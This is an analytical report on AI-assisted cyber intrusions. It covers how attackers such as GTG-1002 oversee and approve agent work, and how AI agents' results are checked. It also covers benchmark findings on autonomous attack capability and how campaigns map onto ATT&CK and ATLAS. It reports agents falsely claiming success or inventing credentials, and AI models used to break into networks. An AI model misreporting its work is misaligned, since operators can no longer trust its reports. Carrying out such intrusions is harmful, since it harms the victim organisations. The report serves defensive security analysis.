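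Unit 42 says in a caption that the actor "sets objectives and makes consequential decisions" while specialised agents carry out the work and adapt to the results. The diagram above the caption, as Cornelißen describes it, shows a person setting goals, judging which paths have succeeded and resuming blocked tasks. Judging a path could mean validating it or deciding that it is worth following, and resuming a task could mean doing it by hand or restarting an agent. The attacker also had the agents produce an 80-page report on the company's weaknesses. But Unit 42 gives no example of a step that waited for the attacker's approval.

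The only step known to have failed was an attempt to plant backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud systems. The company's rules on changing that code, an authorisation point on the victim's side, stopped it. It is unclear from the account whether the agents or the attacker made the attempt.

It is also unclear how Unit 42 learned of the division of labour. During the negotiations, the attacker told Unit 42 that the operation had used frontier AI models and attack frameworks, but an extortionist has good reason to sound formidable. Cornelißen traces the AI attribution to this statement, not to forensic work. Cruz and colleagues do list some technical evidence, including parallel calls to several models, structured notes passing between agents, and scripts that look AI-written. This evidence supports the account of what the agents did, but it reveals much less about the person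 because none of it shows who judged a path or resumed a task.

Other responders have tried to infer people's roles from timing. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu describes a ransomware intrusion at a British school that the security company Bitdefender investigated in 2026. The intruder ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, altered one detail 49 seconds after that, and replaced the whole command after another 47 seconds. A person would usually need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small change. Across nine retries, however, small edits and full rewrites alike came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, while the intruder took minutes to start something new. Baciu infers that a person may have chosen the tasks while a model handled the retries.

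Judged by speed alone, the school intruder would have looked like a person throughout. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals*, Unit 42 found that an AI-driven attack can produce an input every 1.4 seconds, while people typically take 23.9 seconds. The intruder's retries were slower than both. Baciu's argument from the pattern is better than one from pace, but Baciu acknowledges that Bitdefender never saw the intruder's machine and can't rule out someone copying text between a model and the network. Timing also can't distinguish authorisation from validation, because a ten-minute pause looks the same whether the operator is checking a result, deciding what to do about it or taking a break.

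### Instructions written in advance

GTG-2002's file, GTG-20006's skills and GTG-10007's standing instructions shaped what the agents did, and were written before anyone knew what the agents would find. People disagree about whether writing such instructions counts as oversight, even in lawful uses of AI.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that it can. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, she loses the benefit of the secretary. If she only looks at overall patterns afterwards, she may miss a breach of confidence. So she writes down rules, priorities and when it must check with her. Later she reads the records of what it did and revises the rules.

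The argument builds on Sheridan, a human-factors researcher who divided the supervision of an automated system into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The more a system does by itself, the harder it is to monitor without losing the advantage of automation. People therefore put more of their effort into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. GTG-20006's operators, who mostly refined the skills behind their phishing, fit this description fairly well.

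Other research also treats such work as oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes people who correct individual outputs in real time from developers who monitor and change the system as a whole. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they controlled coding agents partly by configuring them before giving them a task. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers, so the study can't establish how common this practice is, but it does show that people who use coding agents for lawful work regard configuring them as part of keeping control.

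However, a written instruction doesn't constrain an agent that can depart from it. GTG-2002's file expressed preferences, and Claude still decided how to get into networks and what to take. Baum and colleagues sort the ways instructions can fail into specification, translation, compliance and inspection. Suppose Marlow's attackers tell an agent to take only customs records. They may have worded the rule badly, the system may turn it into the wrong limits, or the agent may break it. The attackers may also never check what the agent took, and so go on wrongly believing that they control it.

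Some actions also can't be undone. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that review after the fact is not enough for irreversible acts, such as emailing outsiders or changing a live database, when they leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or people's rights. Attackers worry about different risks but face the same difficulty. If a phishing email exposes the group, refining the skill that produced it will only improve later emails.

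Advance instructions are best regarded as oversight only if the operator both inspects the results and revises the instructions, and some condition makes the agent stop and ask. Otherwise they are a general permission. GTG-20006 inspected results and revised its instructions, at least for its phishing. Anthropic does not describe a stopping condition for GTG-2002, GTG-20006 or GTG-10007, whereas GTG-1002's framework had points where Claude waited. GTG-2002 probably needed such conditions least, because the criminal gave new instructions throughout.

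### A few minutes' approval

Even when an AI waits for an operator's approval, the operator may not review its work carefully. In Anthropic's example of a GTG-1002 break-in, the operator spent at most ten minutes reviewing and approving hours of work by Claude, which may be too little time for anyone to judge it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its outputs, and that someone needs to assess the work while it is happening. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a person who approves only an overall plan can't notice mistakes in the details. It also describes asking for approval after an irreversible action as notification rather than control. Part of GTG-1002's approval process resembles this, since Claude had already extracted the records when the operator approved the final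 exfiltration targets.

People also take shortcuts when reviewing an agent's work. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. They settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, even though they were experienced and had their own projects to protect. An operator running several break-ins at once would be at least as tempted to skim.

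But an operator can make a real decision quickly. Before entering the bookings database, Marlow's attackers may need to know only whose it is, what it holds and how likely they are to be noticed. An operator who chose Marlow and built the workflow already knows most of what matters, and she can decide that the database isn't worth the risk without following every command.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for an effective overseer, none of which is time spent. The overseer needs causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough understanding of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. GTG-1002's operator had causal power over the break-in if Claude really waited for an answer. There is no particular reason to doubt the operator's self-control or intention to make the attack succeed. Epistemic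 access is the weak point, because much of what the operator knew came from Claude's own report.

*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on how overseers perceive their responsibility for a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. Because the experiment measured perceptions, it can't show whether GTG-1002's approvals were any good, but it suggests that approval without a real alternative may feel like a formality even to the person giving it.

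The most useful evidence would be a count of how often operators refused approval. If they approved everything, they may have been doing so out of habit, but it could also be because the targets were well chosen. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's diagram of GTG-1002 includes points where a person could send Claude back to do more work, but it doesn't show how often that happened. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring what overseers detect, how well they intervene, whether the system recovers, and how much time and effort they spend. Of these measures, Anthropic has published only the time spent for GTG-1002.

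On present evidence, the short approvals by GTG-1002's operators seem to have been real decisions about whether to proceed, but poor checks on the AI's work. Ten minutes is enough time to decide whether to enter a network, but seldom enough to check hours of the AI's work there.

### Why attackers keep people involved

The decisions people still make are mostly about the campaign's purpose. Anthropic lists target selection, making money from the findings and reviewing results. An agent can discover which of a thousand organisations has a weak password, but it has no stake in which of them matters. GTG-20006 spent several days using stolen software to work out the design and suppliers of a military drone's vision system, which would be worthwhile only for someone who wanted to know about drones.

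Anthropic argues that autonomy reduces the cost of an attack while leaving the possible gain largely unchanged. A person's attention is therefore more useful where it affects the gain, such as on a valuable target or a ransom negotiation, than on repeated scans. Anthropic adds that several of the most serious compromises in its 2026 report came from operations in which a person directed every step. Attackers who want the greatest effect therefore don't always want to minimize human involvement.

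Discretion probably matters too, especially in espionage. A spy hoping to stay in a ministry's network for a year may leave an interesting database alone because opening it would raise an alarm, while an AI agent told to collect everything useful may open it. The AI company can also notice the activity. GTG-1002 avoided notice for a while, but according to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

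Attackers may also keep watch over agents because they fear exposure. The Chinese-speaking group whose workspace Unit 42 found was exposed because an agent started a file server in the wrong folder. People make such mistakes too. Anthropic reports that an operator linked to the criminal collective ShinyHunters exposed a server's address and credentials for the operation's own services. None of these accounts quotes an attacker giving this reason for keeping people involved, so the motive is plausible but inferred.

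There is stronger evidence that people stay involved because the AI's output is unreliable. Claude's results were sometimes exaggerated or invented, so GTG-1002 could not safely act on every report without checking it. Better models may reduce the need for such checks, but someone will still have to decide whom to attack and what to do with the proceeds.

Attackers who steal in bulk can keep fewer roles for themselves. Anthropic describes ShinyHunters affiliates who gave Claude general goals and often did not understand the victim's systems themselves. They could set aims and sell the results, but were poorly placed to validate them. In one affiliate's operation, agents did nearly all the work and collected more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A few bad results matter less to a thief with that many victims than to a spy targeting a single ministry.

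Claims that a campaign needed nobody deserve some caution. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports that the operation Sysdig called JadePuffer still needed a human in the loop, though Sysdig presented it as the first ransomware case run entirely by a language model.

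## Errors by the AI and how its results are checked

GTG-1002's operators had to check what Claude reported, because it exaggerated and sometimes invented its results. According to Anthropic, it claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. In November 2025, Anthropic called this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is still an obstacle a year later, though better models and automatic checks have reduced some errors much more than others.

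### Kinds of error

The simplest error is false success, in which an agent reports that a step worked when it didn't. An agent can also invent data, and the two errors can look the same in a report. If an agent lists a password for Marlow Shipping's payroll server and the password fails, the agent may have found it in an old file or made it up. Anthropic doesn't say how many of GTG-1002's bad credentials were of each kind.

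Details that an AI makes up can also leave traces on the victim's side. One possible example is the eight-minute cloud intrusion that Sysdig reported, in which the attacker's code referred to a repository that did not exist. If a model wrote that reference, probably nobody checked the code before it ran.

An agent can also misjudge the value of accurate information. The public information that Claude reported as critical was presumably accurate, so testing whether it was true would not have shown GTG-1002 that it had little value.

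An agent can also misjudge whether a software flaw is usable. Many flaws can be exploited only under certain conditions, such as when the owner has switched on a particular feature. An agent may correctly find that Marlow runs an out-of-date program but wrongly conclude that the program offers a way in. Sometimes an agent does what the operator asked, but in a way that exposes the operator. Both errors occurred in a 2026 campaign, which is documented in unusual detail because the attacker's own records survived.

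### The DeepSeek-based campaign

Unit 42 discovered this campaign through an exposed server. It places the threat actor in Zhuhai, in southern China, and calls the actor an opportunist and self-described security researcher. The actor maintained a tool that gathered announcements of serious software flaws from 17 sources, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones, and sent alerts over Telegram.

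The actor carried out the attacks with DeepSeek, running it inside Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework, and sending it instructions through Telegram. The actor had set up several other models and coding agents but seems to have barely used most of them. The Claude Code history, for instance, has only ten entries: connection tests, checks on the model and one request to install software.

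Unit 42 recovered one session of the agent's work, from 7 May 2026. The agent started with a known flaw in a program for building AI applications and downloaded published attack code for it. It then used a search engine for internet-connected systems to find 84 installations of the program, checked them, and found one running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because it depended on settings that the target didn't use.

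The agent wrote "exploitable probably 0" in its notes on that product, then looked for a more widely used one. It compared ten product families by their number of online installations and searched for recent attack code, sorted by popularity among programmers. It chose a workflow-automation product with 647,017 installations worldwide, 25,209 of them in China.

The agent sampled about 100 addresses from the Chinese installations and probed roughly 40, most of which did not respond. Three were running vulnerable versions, and one of those had the feature the attack needed, but only for signed-in users. The agent then went back to the attack code and noted that it worked only where the feature was open to everyone. The recovered record ends after the agent scanned more than 50 other Chinese systems and found none that met this condition.

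The actor also worked by hand and had more success, using ordinary scanners and direct attacks to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 programming-notebook systems. Unit 42 also lists attempts on nine web servers and three VPN gateways but does not confirm that any succeeded. The actor manually targeted a government body in Malaysia for several days, adjusting the attack and later hiding behind a proxy. The autonomous session shows no comparable persistence with a single target.

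The actor tried to exploit more than 460 targets through autonomous and manual attacks combined. Unit 42 doesn't break that figure down, so nobody can calculate a success rate for either method. The manual attacks may also have involved AI. The actor had given Codex full access to folders where attack tools were developed, and Unit 42 noticed that these folders matched the successful campaigns. The Codex chats are missing, so Unit 42 could not establish whether Codex had written any of the tools.

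The agent's most damaging mistake was starting a file server in the actor's home folder in response to a Telegram command. Anyone who found the server could read the actor's API keys, attack scripts, target lists and command history, and the agent's session logs. Unit 42 doesn't quote the command, so the actor's wording may be partly to blame. But Unit 42 regards the exposure as unintentional, and the actor was careful elsewhere, for example by emptying folders of attack code after use.

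### How narrow the failure was

Unit 42 says both attacks failed narrowly because of how the targets happened to be configured, and that targets with weaker settings would have been susceptible. It considers the workflow a functioning end-to-end autonomous capability, and it considers the direction of the actor's methods more important than the outcome of this campaign.

The same record supports a more sceptical reading. The agent was stopped by conditions the attack code had depended on from the start, not by bad luck, and it could have read that code properly before it chose targets. It picked the second product by the number of installations and the popularity of the attack code, but neither shows how many installations are open to attack. "End-to-end" also overstates a workflow that never got past first access. The session included no lateral movement, search for credentials inside a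 network or theft, so it doesn't show that the agent could have managed them.

I would also discount Unit 42's claim about speed.

 

It credits the system with doing in minutes targeting analysis that would take hundreds of hours by hand, but the work it describes is a handful of searches and version checks on roughly 40 addresses. Someone with an ordinary scanner, which this actor already had, would not need hundreds of hours for that.

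The agent tried very few systems, and a longer run might well have found a way into something. Suppose it had picked 100 of the 25,209 Chinese installations at random, tested them all properly and found none open to attack. The true share could still have been as high as about 3 per cent, or some 750 systems, because with no successes in *n* independent tries, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3/*n*. In the actual session, most addresses didn't respond and the agent may not have picked them at random, so the results are even weaker evidence about the rest.

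Unit 42 is right that the agent's mistake was easy to correct, because checking the attack's conditions first would have avoided much of the wasted work. But the evidence doesn't show that the campaign almost succeeded. The agent did record its failures as failures, which Claude sometimes didn't do when working for GTG-1002, and then tried something else.

### Three ways of checking

An attacker can check an agent's report by having a person review it, having software retest the claim on the real system, or having a second model assess it. The table shows how each check handles the errors above. Its entries are inferences from how each check works, since no published case measures the checks side by side.

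| Error | Person's review | Machine re-test | Second model's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | Only if the person looks beyond the report | Usually caught | Sometimes, if it sees the raw output |
| Invented data | If the person knows the target well | Caught if the data can be tried, like a password | Sometimes, by comparing the claim with the records |
| Misjudged value | Best chance | Not caught | Possible, but it may share the misjudgement |
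| Unmet precondition | If the person knows the attack | Caught, though perhaps only when the attack fails | Possible before the attack, by reading the code |
| Exposing slip | If the person sees the action beforehand | Only with a test written for it | If it reviews actions as well as reports |

Re-testing a result is a strong check because it doesn't rely on the agent's account. But it only works when the question has a definite answer, such as whether a password is valid, and each new test on the victim's systems gives someone another chance to notice the intrusion.

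Several groups in Anthropic's 2026 account, including GTG-50020, had built re-tests into their workflows. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates also tested what they found before using or selling it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, searched them for credentials developers had left in them, and sent the verified ones to a Telegram group in real time. No person could try each credential at that scale, and an unverified list would be worth little to a buyer.

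The affiliates also graded what they found for resale value. Thieves can judge value by market price, so that judgment is easier to automate for them than for spies, who want to know whether a ministry's document is important.

GTG-50020 was less careful in another workflow, where agents attacked a target's web applications without supervision and collected potential findings and credentials in the operator's workspace. Anthropic does not mention a re-test at the end, so the operator may have had to sort the real findings from the false ones.

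A group can also test on a copy of the target's software in its own lab, as GTG-10007 did. One of its workflows identified more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network appliances in one month, and the group told its agents to require evidence for what they reported. Lab tests don't alert the victim, but an attack that works on the lab copy can still fail if the victim's system is set up differently and doesn't meet the attack's preconditions. Both of the DeepSeek agent's attempts failed because of how the targets were set up.

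GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone, used AI models for some of the checking. The hacktivist's framework managed sub-agents that did reconnaissance, reviewed code and vetted findings from different AI models. Anthropic doesn't explain whether the vetting sub-agents tested the findings or only read them, or how often they rejected one. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list, so plenty of the findings must have been sound, but that doesn't show how much the vetting contributed.

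A second model is easy to add as a check on the results, but it is less independent than a re-test. If it is given only the agent's report, it may detect a contradiction but will probably miss a false statement that is consistent with the rest. Giving it the raw output helps, and using a different model from the agent's may help too, because two copies of the same model are more likely to make the same assumption.

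### How errors add up

Small error rates matter more when each step depends on the one before. Suppose an agent inside Marlow reports that the clerk's password works, that her account opens the file server, that a file there contains an administrator's key, that the key opens the bookings database, and that the database holds the customs records. The operators need all five reports to be true. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, the chance that all five are right is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. At 99 per cent per report, it is 95 per cent.

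The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that whether one report is right doesn't change the odds for the next. Real errors probably cluster, because an agent that has mistaken a contractor's server for Marlow's will get several things wrong for the same reason. Without the assumption, reports that are each 90 per cent reliable could produce an error-free run anywhere from 50 per cent of the time, if no two errors ever fall in the same run, to 90 per cent of the time, if errors always occur together.

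The 59 per cent figure also depends on mistakes going uncorrected. The next step often reveals a mistake. For example, a wrong password fails at the next sign-in, and the agent can then go back. A deliberate re-test can also find mistakes. If a re-test catches nine in ten wrong reports and never rejects a right one, and the agent tries again until a report passes, about 99 per cent of the reports that pass will be right (0.9 divided by 0.91). The chance that all five are right then rises from 59 to about 95 per cent.

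These rates are hypothetical. Neither Anthropic nor Unit 42 has published an error rate for GTG-1002 or the DeepSeek-based campaign, so the calculations show only why attackers would check the AI's results and why a check that takes little effort can be enough.

### A test of where agents get stuck

Results are easier to check in controlled tests than in live cases, because the testers can examine every step and know what success looks like. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open benchmark built on simulated networks, verifies agents' results from evidence instead of accepting their reports. Agents tested on it found flaws that its designers had not included, which a list of expected answers would have missed.

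*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, examines errors in more detail. It covers agents that were already inside a simulated company network and had to move through it. In the system studied, a model makes a plan and an executor runs it. The same model then acts as validator, comparing the output with the criterion for success and deciding whether to continue, retry or stop.

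The study has two scenarios. One starts at an ordinary workstation where an administrator has a session open, and the other starts with administrator's rights on a server that leads to other machines. A penetration testing expert solved both by hand and divided them into nine and ten subtasks. The models attempted each scenario in three ways: with the expert's subtasks, with subtasks they wrote themselves, and with only the objective and what they could observe from the starting point. No defender was active, so the study did not test how well the models would cope with one.

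Agents struggled mostly with obtaining credentials and with lateral movement. In the server scenario, no agent reached the last three of the expert's ten subtasks. Agents repeatedly assumed that credentials for one account would work for another, then switched tools and tried again on the same assumption.

To find the subtasks where a model had trouble, Lohrasbi and colleagues compared the models' tokens, attempts and time on each of the expert's subtasks. For each measure, they calculated how many standard deviations a model was above the group's average, treating anything below average as zero, and then added the three figures. A high score marks a subtask that took one model unusual effort, even if it eventually completed it. The method misses subtasks that were equally demanding for every model.

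Five other models then read each complete record and voted on what had mainly held the agent back. With the expert's subtasks in the workstation scenario, they mostly chose errors in carrying out the plan, such as badly constructed commands. When agents wrote their own subtasks, planning received at least four of the five votes for each of the four models in the main comparison. Across all the models that wrote their own subtasks, 25 of 30 judgements mentioned unsupported assumptions and 20 mentioned missing or unverified preconditions, which was also the DeepSeek agent's problem.

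The agents were also poor at adapting when an approach failed. In the workstation scenario, the judges saw no meaningful adaptation in 5 of 20 judgements when the agents had the expert's subtasks, 15 of 20 when they wrote their own, and all 20 under full autonomy. In one exception, Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned a failed way of getting credentials, tried another and completed the objective. In the server scenario, all 20 judgements found no adaptation even with the expert's subtasks, so autonomy itself may not be what makes agents worse at recovering.

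These fractions are not failure rates, because Lohrasbi and colleagues analysed only the best run for each combination of model, scenario and mode. A set of 20 judgements covers only four runs, each judged five times. The judges were models, and no human experts independently labelled the runs.

The findings on validators are the most relevant to attackers' use of a second model to check results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how cautious the validators' explanations were on a scale from 0 to 1. Explanations of failure scored 0.92, but explanations of success scored only 0.70. The validators tended to claim too much when they judged a step successful, and some accepted as proof that a file had been created or a program had started. The scores rate explanations rather than verdicts, so they don't show how often a validator was wrong. Still, between 72 and 100 per cent of the judges' assessments,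 depending on the setting, named the validator or the surrounding framework as a contributing cause.

### What newer models can do

The main models in the Canadian study date from late 2025, and newer ones do far better in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack alone. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed two of these ranges. It completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company, in 6 of 10 attempts, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The version tested was newer than the one AISI had tested before, and was the first to complete both ranges.

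If the 32 steps were independent and the model had one try at each, it would need a 98.4 per cent success rate per step to finish six times in ten. It can usually try again, so its success rate on a first try may be lower, and its results on long ranges depend on recovering from errors as well as avoiding them. The two ranges were easier to attack than a well-defended company. AISI acknowledged in July 2026 that they started after initial access and lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts.

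AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder test, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route for a model to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same performance.

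Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that successful GPT-6.2 Astra runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took the five hours mentioned in the title. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Lohrasbi and colleagues' agents mostly could not recover in this way, although the two tests used different networks and can't be compared directly.

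Another tester, Irregular, found a similar gap between the OpenAI models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software, that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified.

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network or responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists this among several limits. The range is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no sign-in details. The result is therefore strong evidence about working through a network from a foothold, weaker evidence about getting in from outside, and no evidence about avoiding a security team.

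A range also gives the model a set objective, and AISI can confirm whether the model reached it. GTG-1002's operators had to decide which stolen records mattered, and Zero Energy doesn't test that judgment. A model that solves the range every time might still mistake public information for a discovery.

Attackers can't count on having a frontier model with its safeguards off, but they can download other models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that a downloadable Chinese model matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot recall it.

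## Mapping AI-assisted campaigns onto attack frameworks

AISI can report how far a model got on a test range because the range has a known end point, which real campaigns lack. Each company that investigates a real campaign also describes it in its own terms, so analysts map these accounts onto shared frameworks to compare them. Reports on AI-assisted intrusions mostly use Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, MITRE ATT&CK or MITRE ATLAS. All three are older than agents that can carry out an intrusion, and none has a standard field for recording who made a decision.

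### Three frameworks

The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published the Cyber Kill Chain in 2011. It divides an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious file or code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (opening a channel for sending orders to the compromised machine), and actions on objectives. The attacker has to complete each stage to reach the next, so a defender who stops any one of them stops the attack. The chain gives much less detail about what happens after the break-in. At Marlow Shipping, the search for credentials, the move to the bookings database and the theft of the customs records would all fall into the last stage.

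*Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) keeps the kill chain but describes attacker and defender as adapting to each other throughout it. This suits agents better than a linear sequence does, because an agent's next step depends on the result of its last one.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers have been seen to do. MITRE (2026) describes it as a common language for defenders. A tactic is an aim, such as getting credentials, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. An intruder may use the tactics in any order, skip some and return to others.

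MITRE released the current version of ATT&CK, version 20, on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the Enterprise part, which covers company networks, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have separate parts with 12 tactics each.

The Enterprise part of ATT&CK had 14 tactics until version 19 came out on 28 April 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month explains that version 19 split Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers hiding from defences that still work, and Defense Impairment, which covers breaking them. Studies that refer to 14 tactics, including Anthropic's, use the older list.

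ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, it began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others. The July 2026 version of *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen have the same names as ATT&CK's tactics before the split, and the other two cover getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

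An intruder who uses AI to break into Marlow's file server therefore belongs mainly in ATT&CK, while one who tampers with Marlow's customer-service chatbot belongs in ATLAS. The two catalogues overlap somewhat. For example, ATLAS has an entry for services that resell access to AI models, which mentions attackers who use them to generate malicious commands. A campaign can also belong in both if the intruder uses one model to break in and then attacks another.

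### From behavior to tactic

Suppose Marlow's logs show that the clerk's account opened a settings file on the file server, and that four minutes later someone signed in to the bookings database with a key stored in that file. An analyst first writes down this behavior without interpreting it. She then looks for the matching technique and finds Credentials In Files, under the tactic Credential Access.

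Last, she grades the evidence. The log records both the theft of the key and the sign-in, so she can treat the theft as documented. If it recorded only the sign-in, she could infer that the intruder had found the key somewhere, but not where.

ATT&CK's campaign entries cite a source for each technique but do not grade the evidence. MITRE introduced grades for ATLAS techniques in version 5.0 of the ATLAS data, and its *Updates* (2025) calls them "technique maturity". A technique is feasible if researchers have made it work, demonstrated if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. These grades apply to the technique in general, so they would not help Marlow's analyst say how sure she is about the key.

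Choosing the tactic can take judgment, because the same action can serve several aims. An intruder may sign in with a stolen password to get into a network, stay there, gain more rights or look like an employee. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked group, used a built-in Windows command tool in its intrusions. *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead*, an essay on these frameworks, puts this under Defense Evasion because the group wanted to blend in with administrators. That is a sensible account of the group's purpose, but ATT&CK lists the technique under Execution, so an analyst who followed the catalogue would have counted it there.

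AI agents make the first step harder because much of the evidence in these cases comes from an agent's own reports, and agents sometimes report success when an action failed. An analyst who relied on Claude's reports of stolen credentials in the GTG-1002 campaign would have recorded the use of some that didn't work. Logs from the attacked systems are better evidence, when they are available.

### GTG-1002's phases on the map

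The table maps the six phases in Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 to the Kill Chain and to ATT&CK's current tactics. The choice of tactics for each phase is an interpretation of that account and of the campaign's entry in MITRE ATT&CK. The last two columns are not part of either framework.

| Phase | Kill Chain stage | ATT&CK tactics | Who acted | Who approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets and starting | Reconnaissance | Resource Development, for building the framework | People | The operator's own decision |
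| 2. Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance; Discovery inside networks | Claude | No separate approval described |
| 3. Finding and testing weaknesses | Weaponization, Delivery, Exploitation | Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access | Claude | An operator, before Claude used the attack code to get in |
| 4. Credentials and lateral movement | Actions on Objectives | Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement | Claude | An operator, at least for especially sensitive systems |
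| 5. Data collection | Installation, Actions on Objectives | Discovery, Persistence, Collection, Exfiltration | Claude, with a person directing the final download | An operator, for what to take; nothing described for the hidden account |
| 6. Documentation and handover | None | No close match | Claude, for people to use | No approval described |

If ten people had done all this by hand, the two framework columns would be the same, but the columns about people would change in almost every row.

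The Kill Chain's order also does not match Anthropic's database example, in which Claude created the hidden account, a form of installation, after extracting data. ATT&CK can represent that sequence, but it has no technique for choosing a victim. Lockheed Martin includes target selection in reconnaissance, whereas ATT&CK's reconnaissance techniques cover gathering information. Only the Kill Chain, the older and simpler framework, therefore covers choosing targets, the decision that GTG-1002's operators most clearly kept for themselves.

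For phase 6, MITRE uses a technique called Generate Content, which covers written and audio-visual material. Claude's notes fit that description, but the label doesn't cover how they let a second operator, or a fresh session of Claude, continue the break-in.

The exfiltration description in MITRE's entry mentions one approval, in which the operators reviewed and approved Claude's summary before the data left. Because the description is free text, nobody can search the catalogue for campaigns in which a person approved the theft, or count them.

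Guru and colleagues, whose study of banned accounts includes GTG-1002, report that Claude compressed tens of thousands of a victim's records and prepared them for removal, and that a person then directed the download to the attackers' machine. This makes it more likely that the data was still inside the victim's network when the operator decided to take it, at least in the intrusion they describe.

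The two published mappings of GTG-1002 differ. MITRE's has 26 techniques and sub-techniques, none under Lateral Movement, although the entry's introduction lists lateral movement among the operations. Guru and colleagues count 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics that ATT&CK then had, and two of those they name belong to Lateral Movement. Anthropic could use its own logs, while MITRE relied on Anthropic's published report. MITRE also recorded the sign-ins with stolen credentials as Valid Accounts, a technique that describes the same behavior but belongs to other tactics.

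At least one of MITRE's choices looks wrong. MITRE lists the group's penetration-testing servers under Compromise Infrastructure, which covers taking over other people's machines, but it describes the group only as operating them. Acquire Infrastructure would fit better. Small disagreements like this are normal in this work, so the difference between a campaign using 26 techniques and one using 30 should carry little weight.

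### Unit 42's ATLAS labels

The report on the ten-hour intrusion that Unit 42 investigated includes a table that maps the attacker's actions to both ATT&CK and ATLAS. Cruz and colleagues present the table as an illustration. None of its six ATLAS labels matches its identifier, though the ATT&CK names do.

| ATLAS identifier | Unit 42's label | MITRE's name |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0000 | Initial Access | Search Open Technical Databases |
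| AML.T0002 | AI-Automated Reconnaissance | Acquire Public AI Artifacts |
| AML.T0010 | ML/DevOps Pipeline Interception | AI Supply Chain Compromise |
| AML.T0014 | Credentials Harvesting | Discover AI Model Family |
| AML.T0016 | Privilege Escalation via Automated Pivot | Obtain Capabilities |
| AML.T0043 | LLM Invocations via Stolen API Keys | Craft Adversarial Data |

A recent change to the catalogue is an unlikely explanation, because MITRE's list shows that the first five of these entries were created in May 2021. The two names are closest for AML.T0010, since both concern the systems that build and deliver software, but MITRE's entry is about compromising the components of an AI system. ATLAS does include Initial Access, but as a tactic with a different identifier.

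The labels also reflect a misunderstanding of what ATLAS is for. "AI-Automated Reconnaissance" describes an attacker using AI, but the target was the company's internal network rather than an AI system. A correct table would probably leave most of the ATLAS column empty. The main exception is the last row, where the attacker used stolen keys to run the victim's own AI models. ATLAS covers stolen keys to AI services under Valid Accounts (AML.T0012).

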